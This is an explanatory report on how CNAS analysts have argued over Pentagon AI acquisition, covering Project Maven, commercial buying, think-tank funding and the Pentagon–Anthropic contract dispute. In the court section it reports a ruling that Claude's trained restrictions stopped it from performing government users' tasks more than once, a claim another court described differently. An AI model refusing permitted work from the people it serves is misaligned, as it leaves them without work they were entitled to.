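# How CNAS analysts have argued over defense AI acquisition and reliance on commercial firms

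## CNAS, and how the Pentagon came to buy its AI

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that studies national security and defense policy. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007. For years its analysts have argued over how the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since late 2025) should obtain artificial intelligence. Most want it to buy more from commercial firms, and faster. Some of the same analysts also warn about relying on a few private companies for technology that the military cannot easily replace or inspect.

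CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy and states that its publications reflect "the views of their authors alone". Two programs produce most of its work on this subject. The Defense Program writes about strategy, budgets and the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the military). The Technology and National Security Program writes about AI and the competition with China over it.

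People often move between CNAS and government. At least 16 former affiliates had joined the Biden administration by February 2021, according to Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021). But in 2026, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, the Pentagon said it would limit its ties with CNAS and other think tanks as part of a policy barring service members from certain fellowships.

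### Building, buying and the arrangements in between

The Pentagon can have government engineers write its software, in which case the government owns the code and can change it at will. It can also pay a contractor for custom development, as it does for most weapons. Officials specify what they want, the contractor builds it, and the public pays for the engineering. In commercial buying, a company develops a product for the civilian market with its own money, and the Pentagon buys it with little or no change. Many customers then share the development cost, but the company decides what the product is and how it will change.

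Large AI models have made a mixed arrangement common. A company trains a general-purpose model for everyone, then lets a copy run on government networks, including classified ones, often inside another company's application. The military keeps its data on its own side, while the company controls the model's design, training and later versions. An officer using such a system may depend on one firm for the model, another for the cloud servers and a third for the application.

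### How the Pentagon ordinarily buys

Acquisition is the process that takes equipment from an idea to the field. Ordinarily, a military service first writes a requirement, a formal account of what the equipment must do. The requirement must then be funded in a budget that officials start to assemble about two years before the money arrives and that Congress approves for specified purposes. A program office can then run a competition and sign a contract. The contractor develops the system, testers check it against the requirement, and production follows. A project that gets through becomes a "program of record", with its own line in the budget. Many prototypes work but never get a budget line, and people in defense acquisition call the gap between the two the "valley of death".

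For a warship this order makes some sense, since changing the design late is ruinous and the ship will serve for decades. The rules also protect public money and treat competing bidders fairly. They suit software badly because users find out what they need by using it and development never really finishes.

The mismatch is worse with AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first large AI project, explained why to a Stanford class in 2020, according to a paraphrase by Steve Blank, one of its teachers. A model is trained on one set of data and then used in conditions that differ from it. When his team's software was first used in Afghanistan, it could not recognize women in full-length burkas, because nobody had trained it on such images. The remedy was to keep collecting data from the field, retraining the model and sending out new versions. Shanahan thought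 an AI tool would become useless after six months without updates. He wanted to end the practice of making operators take what they get and wait five years for the next version.

The same rules favor companies that already know them. Two decades of mergers had reduced more than 75 defense firms to five giants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), and newcomers had trouble entering the market. SpaceX and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, each had to sue the government to change how it awarded contracts. CNAS's *Integration for Innovation* (2024), the work of a task force on defense technology, cites these lawsuits as proof of institutional resistance.

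The Pentagon has ways around the ordinary procurement process, two of which Project Maven used. An "other transaction" agreement is exempt from most procurement regulations. A "broad agency announcement" invites companies to propose ways of reaching a research goal, so officials need not fix the specification in advance.

### Project Maven

Maven, the Pentagon's first big AI purchase, began because drones and other aircraft were sending back more video than analysts could watch, even in twelve-hour shifts. Shanahan's team searched the military's own laboratories before turning to industry. By his account in Blank's write-up, they found excellent research but nothing that would be ready soon. The Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley and In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment fund, then pointed out how much video YouTube took in every day. Commercial companies already had working tools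 for this kind of problem.

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that created the project in 2017. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco (2024) reconstructed much of what followed from interviews with officers, officials and contractors. Work appointed Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, to run the project day to day. As integrator, the contractor ECS Federal found software companies, hired them as subcontractors and dropped those that disappointed.

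Google was the best known of the early suppliers. It signed on in September 2017 to provide AI tools for analyzing drone footage, as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The public learned of the deal in March 2018. The next month, about 4,000 employees signed a letter protesting that "Google should not be in the business of war", according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). Nearly a dozen people resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) noted that the company did not promise to stay out of other military AI work.

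The Pentagon lost a supplier because the people who made the technology objected to its use, not because anything was wrong with the product. That risk hardly arises with a firm that makes only weapons. Blank saw a forgotten lesson in how twentieth-century companies kept separate federal divisions that worked only for the government, while their other employees did commercial work.

Maven survived, and the way its contracts were structured probably helped. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies in the coalition that built Maven's later system, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. Her interviewees put the number as high as 70. About 70 percent of the money came through a broad agency announcement, which let managers set new goals every 90 days. At times they gave two companies the same task to see whose approach worked better. A separate firm, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous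 testing.

Even so, Work was disappointed for a while. He told Paul Scharre of CNAS in 2020 that Maven was supposed to make fighting units want AI but had stayed mostly on the intelligence side (CNAS, *Transcript from Military AI Applications*, 2020). That changed through the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, its soldiers and the companies' engineers developed the Maven Smart System. The software pulls in data from satellites and other sensors, and its algorithms help soldiers pick out possible targets. It then sends strike requests up the chain of command for approval. Engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises and went with them on deployments. When a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it.

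Probasco reported that, with the system, about 20 people matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. That comparison rests on what the corps had demonstrated by 2024, and most of her sources had built, run or used the system, so it is better evidence of what Maven could do with experienced users than of how it would perform in a long war. She also found a weakness in the business arrangements. The corps' version was not a program of record, and some companies worked at a loss or before they had a signed contract, which a large firm can afford for a time but many start-ups cannot.

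Palantir began as one of ECS Federal's many subcontractors and rose to share the lead, as the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software. A program manager can swap one image-recognition algorithm for another without most soldiers noticing. Replacing the screen they have trained on, and the steps by which they pass a target from one desk to the next, is much harder. This creates a risk of vendor lock-in, in which leaving a supplier would take so much money or time, or lose so much function, that the buyer stays against its interest.

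By 2026, the US military was using systems descended from Maven to help identify and rank thousands of targets in its strikes on Iran, according to *Project Maven* (2026), CNAS's notice for a March event. Users of the Maven Smart System could by then also use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Scharre pointed out, in remarks reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Defense Department*, that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's tools in the Iran operations even as it moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) describes the quarrel over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance that preceded that move.

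Google, which had returned to military work, signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the protesting employees appeared to have little leverage this time. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites contract records showing that the military has worked closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

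### The authors

Work, who started Maven, and Shanahan, who ran it, both went on to write for CNAS. Work had led the center before he became deputy secretary, and he returned as a distinguished senior fellow. He tends to favor pushing change from the top. In the 2020 conversation he proposed holding back five percent of the defense budget and awarding it to whichever services brought the best ideas for military autonomy. Shanahan left Maven to found the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was meant to spread AI across the Pentagon but began with no staff, money or offices. He has seen a supplier withdraw and knows how little the government had in-house.

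Ellen Lord and Michael Brown chaired the 2024 task force with Work, and both sit on CNAS's board of advisors. Lord came from the defense industry and was the Pentagon's top acquisition official from 2017 to 2021. Brown directed the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that brings commercial technology into the military, from 2018 to 2022. He is now a partner at Shield Capital, a venture firm that invests in the kind of companies the task force wants the Pentagon to buy from.

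Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, came to the subject as an Army Ranger in Iraq. In 2007 his unit found a roadside bomb, and he expected a man in a heavy suit to defuse it, but a small robot arrived instead. He later led the Pentagon working group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons, and joined CNAS after leaving government in 2013. In *Four Battlegrounds*, his book on AI and power, he warns against losing military dominance to China by moving too slowly. He told TIME that he also fears accidents with military AI, and acknowledged that this puts him in a minority among national security specialists.

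Anne Neuberger led the National Security Agency's cybersecurity directorate and then served in the Biden White House as deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology.

### Who pays for the work

Many of the companies with a stake in these arguments donate to CNAS. Its latest published donor list covers October 2023 to September 2024 and groups gifts into bands by amount. The table shows the main technology and defense firms on that list.

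| Size of gift | Technology firms and defense start-ups | Established defense contractors |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 and above | Amazon, Microsoft | Northrop Grumman |
| $250,000 to $499,999 | Google | |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | Amazon Web Services, Meta, Nvidia | Boeing, Booz Allen Hamilton, Leidos, Lockheed Martin, RTX |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | Anduril, Palantir | BAE Systems |
| $25,000 to $49,999 | Scale AI, Skydio | General Dynamics, L3Harris |

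The donor list includes several Pentagon offices, and Brown, Lord and Work as individuals, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Another donor in the top band is Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Its grants page lists $5.1 million over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy and governance.

Critics see a conflict of interest in CNAS's funding from Pentagon contractors. Ben Freeman, who helped build the Quincy Institute's think tank funding tracker, argued that think tanks hesitate to criticize a contractor whose money they might lose. The institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that CNAS took $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, the second-highest sum among think tanks that disclose their donors. The Quincy Institute (2025) also ranked CNAS second for 2019 to 2023, with $6.6 million.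 These totals seem to leave out much of the technology money, because Amazon, Microsoft and Northrop Grumman each gave at least $500,000 in the year to September 2024, together more than $1.42 million.

The more specific complaint is about disclosure. A 2021 study by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, found that a CNAS paper had urged the military to spend tens of billions of dollars on additional B-21 bombers without mentioning that their manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, was a major donor. One of the study's authors, writing in Responsible Statecraft, conceded that it is hard to tell whether companies' donations influence people's views or companies simply give to people who already agree with them. The Quincy Institute, which publishes that magazine, favors a more restrained foreign policy and disagrees with CNAS's outlook.

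CNAS responds that it keeps "strict intellectual independence and sole editorial direction and control" over its work. It accepts each gift on the written condition that it retains full control of anything the gift helps fund, and it names its donors once a year. It also tells prospective corporate partners that they will "shape strategic policy conversations", which is in tension with its claim of independence.

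The donors' interests in commercial AI differ, since Anduril may win a contract that Northrop Grumman loses. But hardly any of the companies on the list would profit if the Pentagon bought less and built more itself. The 2024 task force report, which calls for faster buying from old and new suppliers, credits "support to the Defense program" in its acknowledgments and names no donor there.

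## The case for buying from commercial firms, and faster

Most CNAS authors base the case for buying faster from commercial firms on two claims: private companies make the best AI, and the Pentagon's institutions keep it from the soldiers and analysts who could use it.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. CNAS's 2024 task force on defense technology noted that business spending on research and development overtook the government's in the 1970s and made up over 71 percent of the American total by 2022. This happened because companies spent far more, not because the government cut back. Of the 14 technologies the Pentagon lists as critical, the task force counted 11 that come largely from outside the established defense industry. The imbalance is greater still in AI, where industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, according to Stanford researchers cited in *Artificial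 Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

### Inventing a technology and learning to use it

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) made the fullest argument for the second claim. He names four things that decide which countries gain most from AI: data, computing power, talent and institutions. In a podcast interview about the book, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he saw no clear Chinese lead in data, because American companies have more users worldwide even though China has more internet users. He said the United States has a commanding lead in computing power because it controls the market for chipmaking equipment together with Japan and the Netherlands. It also attracts talent, and 90 percent of the Chinese students who take a computer science doctorate in America stay there.

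By institutions, Scharre means the organizations, including the military, that turn the other three into something useful. He thinks they may matter most, and he points to the history of military aviation. Americans invented the airplane, but by the Second World War every great power had airplanes, so the invention gave them no meaningful advantage. Working out what to do with airplanes mattered more. Britain had the technology for aircraft carriers but fell behind Japan and the United States because of squabbles within its military.

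The Pentagon faces the same problem with AI, in his view, and starts from a poor position. Stealth technology came out of secret defense laboratories and gave the United States a major lead, but AI comes from companies, and both the American and Chinese militaries are trying to bring it in from outside. Large firms such as Microsoft can absorb the cost of Pentagon rules, while start-ups often cannot. One company that had done early work on recognizing objects in radar images told Scharre that it had to make a compliance officer one of its first hires. It eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, which had the staff to handle the paperwork, so the Pentagon lost an independent bidder.

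Scharre also gave an example of what such a bidder can do. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest for software that could fly a fighter jet in simulated combat. Heron Systems, a small, little-known firm, beat Lockheed Martin in the final and then an experienced human pilot.

Scharre's book does warn about technology companies, describing Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google as "independent centers of power, often at odds with government on specific issues" (quoted in *AI At War*, King's 2023 review of the book). But in 2023 Scharre worried mostly about the military's access to their technology. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that military leaders had panicked when Google left Project Maven, and that their fear had not come true because new defense start-ups had appeared and every major technology company was working with the military again. His book even counts companies'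 ability to refuse the state as a strength, because it helps a democracy resist autocracy.

King, a professor of war studies, liked the book but doubted that AI would change combat itself. He argued that machine learning finds patterns in its training data and fails when conditions change, as they constantly do in a city full of soldiers and civilians. He expected AI to be used mainly for intelligence work. Scharre largely agrees about machine learning's weakness, and describes Marines who defeated a person-detecting AI by somersaulting toward it or hiding under a cardboard box.

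King's forecast has held up well for drones. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) found that drones still need a good deal of help from human pilots. But King misread Scharre's list when he explained "institutions" as "tech companies". By that definition, the United States is already ahead. Scharre also included the Pentagon's habits, which could waste the companies' lead.

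### What holds the Pentagon back

Megan Lamberth and Martijn Rasser examined those habits three years earlier in CNAS's *Institutional Roadblocks to the Defense Department’s Adoption of AI* (2020). They accepted that slow purchasing and a shortage of technical staff were serious problems, and described three more barriers.

One barrier was organizational. People resist a technology that threatens their role, whether they are pilots or personnel clerks, and a department with so many competing missions moves slowly anyway. The technological barrier was that officials did not understand what AI can do, so they asked for too much and lost faith when they did not get it. Lamberth and Rasser partly blamed vendors for this, because they overpromised and sometimes lied about their products. They called the last barrier conceptual. People associated AI with futuristic robot weapons and stopped calling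 a tool AI once it worked, so they overlooked the many useful systems they already had.

Their remedies included AI training for everyone in the department, especially acquisition specialists. The need for training qualifies the case for speed, because if officials cannot tell a good product from an oversold one, buying faster will also bring in bad products faster.

The CNAS task force that Work, Lord and Brown chaired, with Andrew Metrick as its executive director, asked whether the law was the obstacle. It concluded that the Pentagon could already field equipment and software much faster under existing authorities. Some teams had done so, especially in wartime, but the department did not do it routinely, because its culture rewards following the process and punishes people who take sensible risks. From the successes, the task force drew seven factors:

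- Support from senior leaders, with money and people behind it.
- A product team with real authority, which brings together operators, engineers, contracting staff and budget officials.
- A statement of the problem that is specific enough to guide the work without dictating the solution.
- Early and repeated trials with the people who will use the product.
- "Acquisition tradecraft", or knowing which kinds of contract exist and when to use each.
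- A transition partner, meaning an office that will take the product over from its developers and sustain it.
- Consistent funding.

SpaceX's and Palantir's lawsuits fit this diagnosis. Palantir challenged the Army's contracting practices and won in 2016, which showed that officials had not followed the existing rules. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2019 over contracts for building rockets. The task force calls the two companies the most successful large-scale disruptors in the defense market. A start-up with no money for lawyers would probably have given up. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the Army War College, also attributes the American lag in military AI to institutions and proposes five reforms that need no new legal authority.

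Consistent funding is the factor the Pentagon can do least about. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of acquisition that put "speed and volume above all else". Philip Sheers, Carlton Haelig and Stacie Pettyjohn replied in CNAS's *Budgetary Own Goals Undermine “Speed and Volume”* (2025) that the plan would fail unless Congress passed budgets on time. Congress had passed a defense budget on time once in 17 years. The Pentagon began each of the other years with a shutdown or a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds spending at the previous year's level. Altogether it spent six and a half of those 17 years without a regular budget.

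Under a stopgap, funded work can generally continue, but new projects wait. Four months is a long wait for AI tools, which Shanahan warned need constant updating. The 2025 shutdown lasted more than 40 days and halted payments on many contracts. Sheers, Haelig and Pettyjohn expect such gaps to hurt small suppliers most. Large companies, meanwhile, hesitate to build factories when they cannot trust the government to keep buying.

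Their argument is about weapons production more than software, but it weakens the task force's claim that existing authorities are enough. The task force itself recommended that Congress provide money on time and let officials move it between uses during the year, and only Congress can make those changes, even if the Pentagon's culture improves.

### GenAI.mil and the furthest version of the argument

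Joshua Marcuse thinks the Pentagon has already broken the old pattern. In CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), he describes the department's internal platform for commercial AI models, which launched 54 days after the order. By August 2026 the platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 percent of the defense workforce. Users had built 100,000 custom agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) and processed about 11 million documents.

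Marcuse is director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, which helped build the platform, and he previously ran the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology. His essay is part of a series that CNAS published with "corporate support", though the credit line does not name the companies.

He concludes that the government can adopt a technology earlier than most large companies do, and that it can get the same products as everyone else at the same time. Google, for example, released its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to consumers and the Pentagon on the same day, May 19, 2026. Only a year earlier, he writes, many vendors planned to charge the government extra for new versions, if they offered them at all. In its January AI strategy, the Pentagon had asked for new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) within 30 days of release, according to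 War on the Rocks.

His last and most radical conclusion is that the Pentagon should move away from government-only data centers and run more of its AI on the infrastructure that commercial customers use. He argues that military demand for AI computing far exceeds what the government's own facilities could supply, and that chips and electricity are too scarce for the country to duplicate that infrastructure for the government. He also considers a few government sites easier to attack than a large commercial network.

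The scarcity argument is serious, but Marcuse asks the Pentagon to find "secure ways" of doing this without describing any. That is a large gap, since the government isolated those data centers for security. The change would also send more public money to companies that own commercial data centers, including Google. The GenAI.mil figures show that people use the platform, but not whether their work is better. In June, Scharre proposed that the Pentagon track monthly users too, but he also wanted detailed assessments of whether AI had improved accuracy, cost and speed.

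Other essays in CNAS's series *The New American Defense Industrial Base* are about the start-ups and their investors, and some are more guarded. In "From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base", Brian Katz calls the boom in defense technology real, but his title suggests that the start-ups have yet to make that change. In "Defense Tech's Big Test", Mela Louise Norman sees the beginning of the largest wave of private capital the defense sector has ever had.

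Susanna Blume, a former Pentagon director of cost assessment, led the series and closed it with CNAS's *Where Do We Go from Here?* (2026). Investors now pay to develop products they think the Pentagon would want if it saw them, which could save time and public money. But Blume calls the step from a promising technology to one troops use in large numbers "devilishly difficult", and she points out that the older contractors still make most of the equipment. Those contractors largely deliver what the department asks for, so part of the trouble is that the department does not know what it wants or explains it badly. She tells investors to stay realistic about security rules and funding delays, which will not go away. Even Marcuse reports that investors complain the Pentagon has not yet moved its multibillion-dollar programs toward the new firms on any scale.

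### How much of the delay comes from acquisition

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research group GovAI, uses autonomous drones as his test case and lists eight barriers to military AI: technical, cultural, bureaucratic, political, industrial, testing, integration and oversight problems. Purchasing rules fall mainly under bureaucracy, so by his account acquisition reform deals with only part of the delay.

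The Army's experience with the Shadow drone shows how little purchasing can matter. The Army already had the drones, so faster buying would not have helped. From about 2014 it paired Shadows with Apache helicopters and treated them as extra eyes for the pilots. The pairing worked badly, and some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army kept the program until 2025, partly because officers who reported success got promoted and junior leaders had no good way to report failure. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, admits that the Army honored it partly for its commitment to the pairing.

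Acquisition clearly was the problem with Replicator, which the Biden administration started in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It delivered only hundreds. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler why. Replicator had no budget of its own, so its money came through the military services, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of officers chose the aircraft. Most of those delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition. In the task force's terms, Replicator had the backing of a senior leader, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, but lacked an empowered team and secure funding.

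GenAI.mil avoided many of these difficulties because it is software, so nobody had to build a factory for it or redesign a fighting unit around it. Steckler expects software to spread more easily than drones, though with some trouble. Commercial models have already had a large effect on one task, processing targets. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to the Maven Smart System raised it to 5,000. Steckler warns against treating such counts as success, because the bombing of Iran brought few of the strategic results the United States wanted.

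GAO's auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions, four of them at the Pentagon, across four agencies, a sample too small to represent the whole government. Officials at every agency they interviewed complained that traditional contracting is too slow for AI. Staff of an Army AI project said that five years of development followed by years of maintenance made no sense for this technology. But slow contracting was only one of six common problems, along with a shortage of experts, unclear rights over data and intellectual property, vague requirements, the difficulty of testing, and unpredictable prices.

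Several of these problems get worse when an agency hurries. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as soon as possible. Officials later could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables because the contracts were not clear enough about what the vendors owed. They are now writing performance measures into the follow-on contracts. For targeting software on a new infantry vehicle, the Army received proposals with license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. It was able to refuse them because it had not yet committed itself. The auditors also found that the Pentagon had no systematic way of recording such lessons, so each office had to work out for itself how to buy AI.

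Acquisition is therefore a bottleneck, and the CNAS authors are right to want it fixed. But officials spend much of the time before signing deciding what they need and what the vendor must provide. Steckler thinks the current reforms could weaken this work. The Pentagon has abolished its notoriously slow system for approving requirements, which had at least shown companies what the military needed. It also cut about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, leaving fewer people to judge what companies offer.

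### What rivals can also buy

A harder question for the majority view is whether commercial AI can give the United States any lasting advantage. Scharre (2026) answers mostly no in *Losing the War of the Future*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay. He describes the United States and China as essentially equal in AI technology. Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, in part because Chinese companies use the American models to train their own at a fraction of the cost. He expects that within months China's military will have models as capable as those the United States used against Iran, and that other armed groups will get such tools too.

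In 2023, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that China could not compete in the most advanced AI without American-controlled chips. He now thinks copying has largely cancelled the advantage this gave the United States at the frontier. He still wants strict chip controls, because a military needs computing power to run AI at scale even when its models match its rival's.

Scharre argues that parity makes fast adoption more important, because if everyone can get the same model, the military that learns to use it first has the advantage, as with aircraft carriers. He cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that opponents were on average less than three years apart in technology. Since most wars are between sides with similar equipment, the difference lies in how they use it. This supports buying quickly, but buying is a smaller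 part of the work than changing how units train and fight, which vendors can't do for them.

Scharre and Marcuse agree that a lead in AI models will not last and that computing power will matter more, but they propose different policies. Scharre would deny chips to China and have the Pentagon report how much computing power it has, as the Navy reports its ships. Marcuse would merge much of the Pentagon's computing with the commercial supply.

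Commercial buying does not work for small drones. They too grew out of a civilian market, but the Chinese company DJI dominates it, and the Pentagon will not depend on China, its main rival, for equipment. It buys American drones that cost far more and often still contain Chinese parts. Scharre reports that Ukraine makes four million drones a year while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. The United States does not yet have an industry of any scale that could supply small drones cheaply, so the government would have to help create one with years of steady orders.

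Scharre hopes, at best, for a longer American lead in AI. It might be extended from three months to 18 if the government sanctions companies that copy American models and American companies hold back their most dangerous ones. But the military can use that time only if it has access to models that are not on general sale, which requires a closer relationship with the companies than an ordinary customer has. Scharre therefore criticizes the Pentagon's leaders for trying to coerce Anthropic in their contract dispute, which he says has turned many AI engineers against military work.

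## Who sets the terms when a private company supplies the model

The contract dispute that Scharre criticizes began over one clause. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

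Anthropic's usage policy for Claude Gov, the military's version of the model, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used the model. The Pentagon at first saw no security risk in the limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

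### From a clause to a blacklist

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this a general rule. In the same AI strategy that called for new models within 30 days, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it.

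Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military had no interest in either use but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). The dispute was therefore less about a planned operation than about who held the veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

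Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. That designation is a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from specified military contracts. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

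Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial dealings with the company, though he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The formal letter reached Anthropic later that day.

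### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to actions under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The older law defines supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, while the 2018 act refers to "any person".

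On August 27 Judge Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had backed away from its assertion that the company had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was that officials no longer trusted a company that criticized them in the press. Lin found that they had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech.

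On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority opinion rests on doubt about whether Claude would do what the military asked. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that such a refusal is not protected speech.

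Lin had described similar events very differently. In the refusals she examined, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question about the operation with a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. The majority still has a point about the technology, because training can make a model refuse a task at a bad moment. But that is true of every supplier's model, so it is a better reason to test all of them than to ban one.

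Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The full court had not decided by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would agree because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the two decisions seem to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but not order contractors to drop Anthropic altogether.

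### Scharre, Shanahan and Neuberger

At a CNAS panel on March 10, Scharre called the designation an act of "retribution", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). He said the label is meant to keep out foreign technology that could be used for espionage or sabotage, and that the government had earlier applied it to the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. He also saw a contradiction in the use of Anthropic's tools against Iran, which the United States attacked within 24 hours of the designation. He argued that either the military needed the technology or it was so dangerous that nobody should use it.

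The contradiction is weaker than it sounds, because an army cannot replace its software on the first day of a war, even software it distrusts. The threat to use the Defense Production Act fits Scharre's reading better, since it would have forced a supposedly dangerous company to remain a supplier. The Pentagon could answer that the danger lay in Anthropic's restrictions, which either measure would have removed from its systems. That answer does not explain Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, because a contractor that uses Claude for its payroll puts no military system at risk.

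Shanahan posted his view on LinkedIn on February 26, the day before the deadline, and Marcus reprinted it with his permission in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Shanahan wrote that he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he had had for Google in 2018, though people might have expected him, as the former head of Maven, to side with the Pentagon. He thought it "ludicrous even to suggest" putting any current large language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. The Pentagon's own directive on such weapons would, at least in theory, forbid it without enough human oversight.

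Shanahan called both of Anthropic's limits reasonable, but his technical argument covers only the weapons. About mass surveillance he wrote just "No thanks." The argument could also stop applying as models improve, because it concerns a model "in its current form". But he went well beyond Anthropic's two limits in the fuller text, quoted in newscontroller's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat* (2026), where he warned that frontier models are not ready for national security work at all and that relying on them too much is "a recipe for catastrophe". At the March panel he called the break shortsighted and predicted, "We're going to regret this decision someday."

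Neuberger, who sits on CNAS's board, sided with the Pentagon on the main point. In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley*, published on March 20, 2026, she wrote that Anthropic "overreached" when it pressed for restrictions beyond those in law. She argued that Congress and the courts should decide which uses of AI are acceptable, because a company isn't accountable for protecting the country. In her view, if Anthropic thought surveillance law was inadequate, it should have explained the problem to Congress and asked for a better law.

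Her account shows why Anthropic was worried. She writes that broadly collecting data about Americans is illegal, but analyzing data bought from commercial brokers is legal. She does not see why the Pentagon wanted the freedom to do this with AI, since finding unknown terrorists at home is normally the FBI's job. She also holds that a national security agency must always ask whether an action is wise as well as lawful. She learned this at the National Security Agency, which made her its first chief risk officer soon after Edward Snowden leaked its surveillance secrets.

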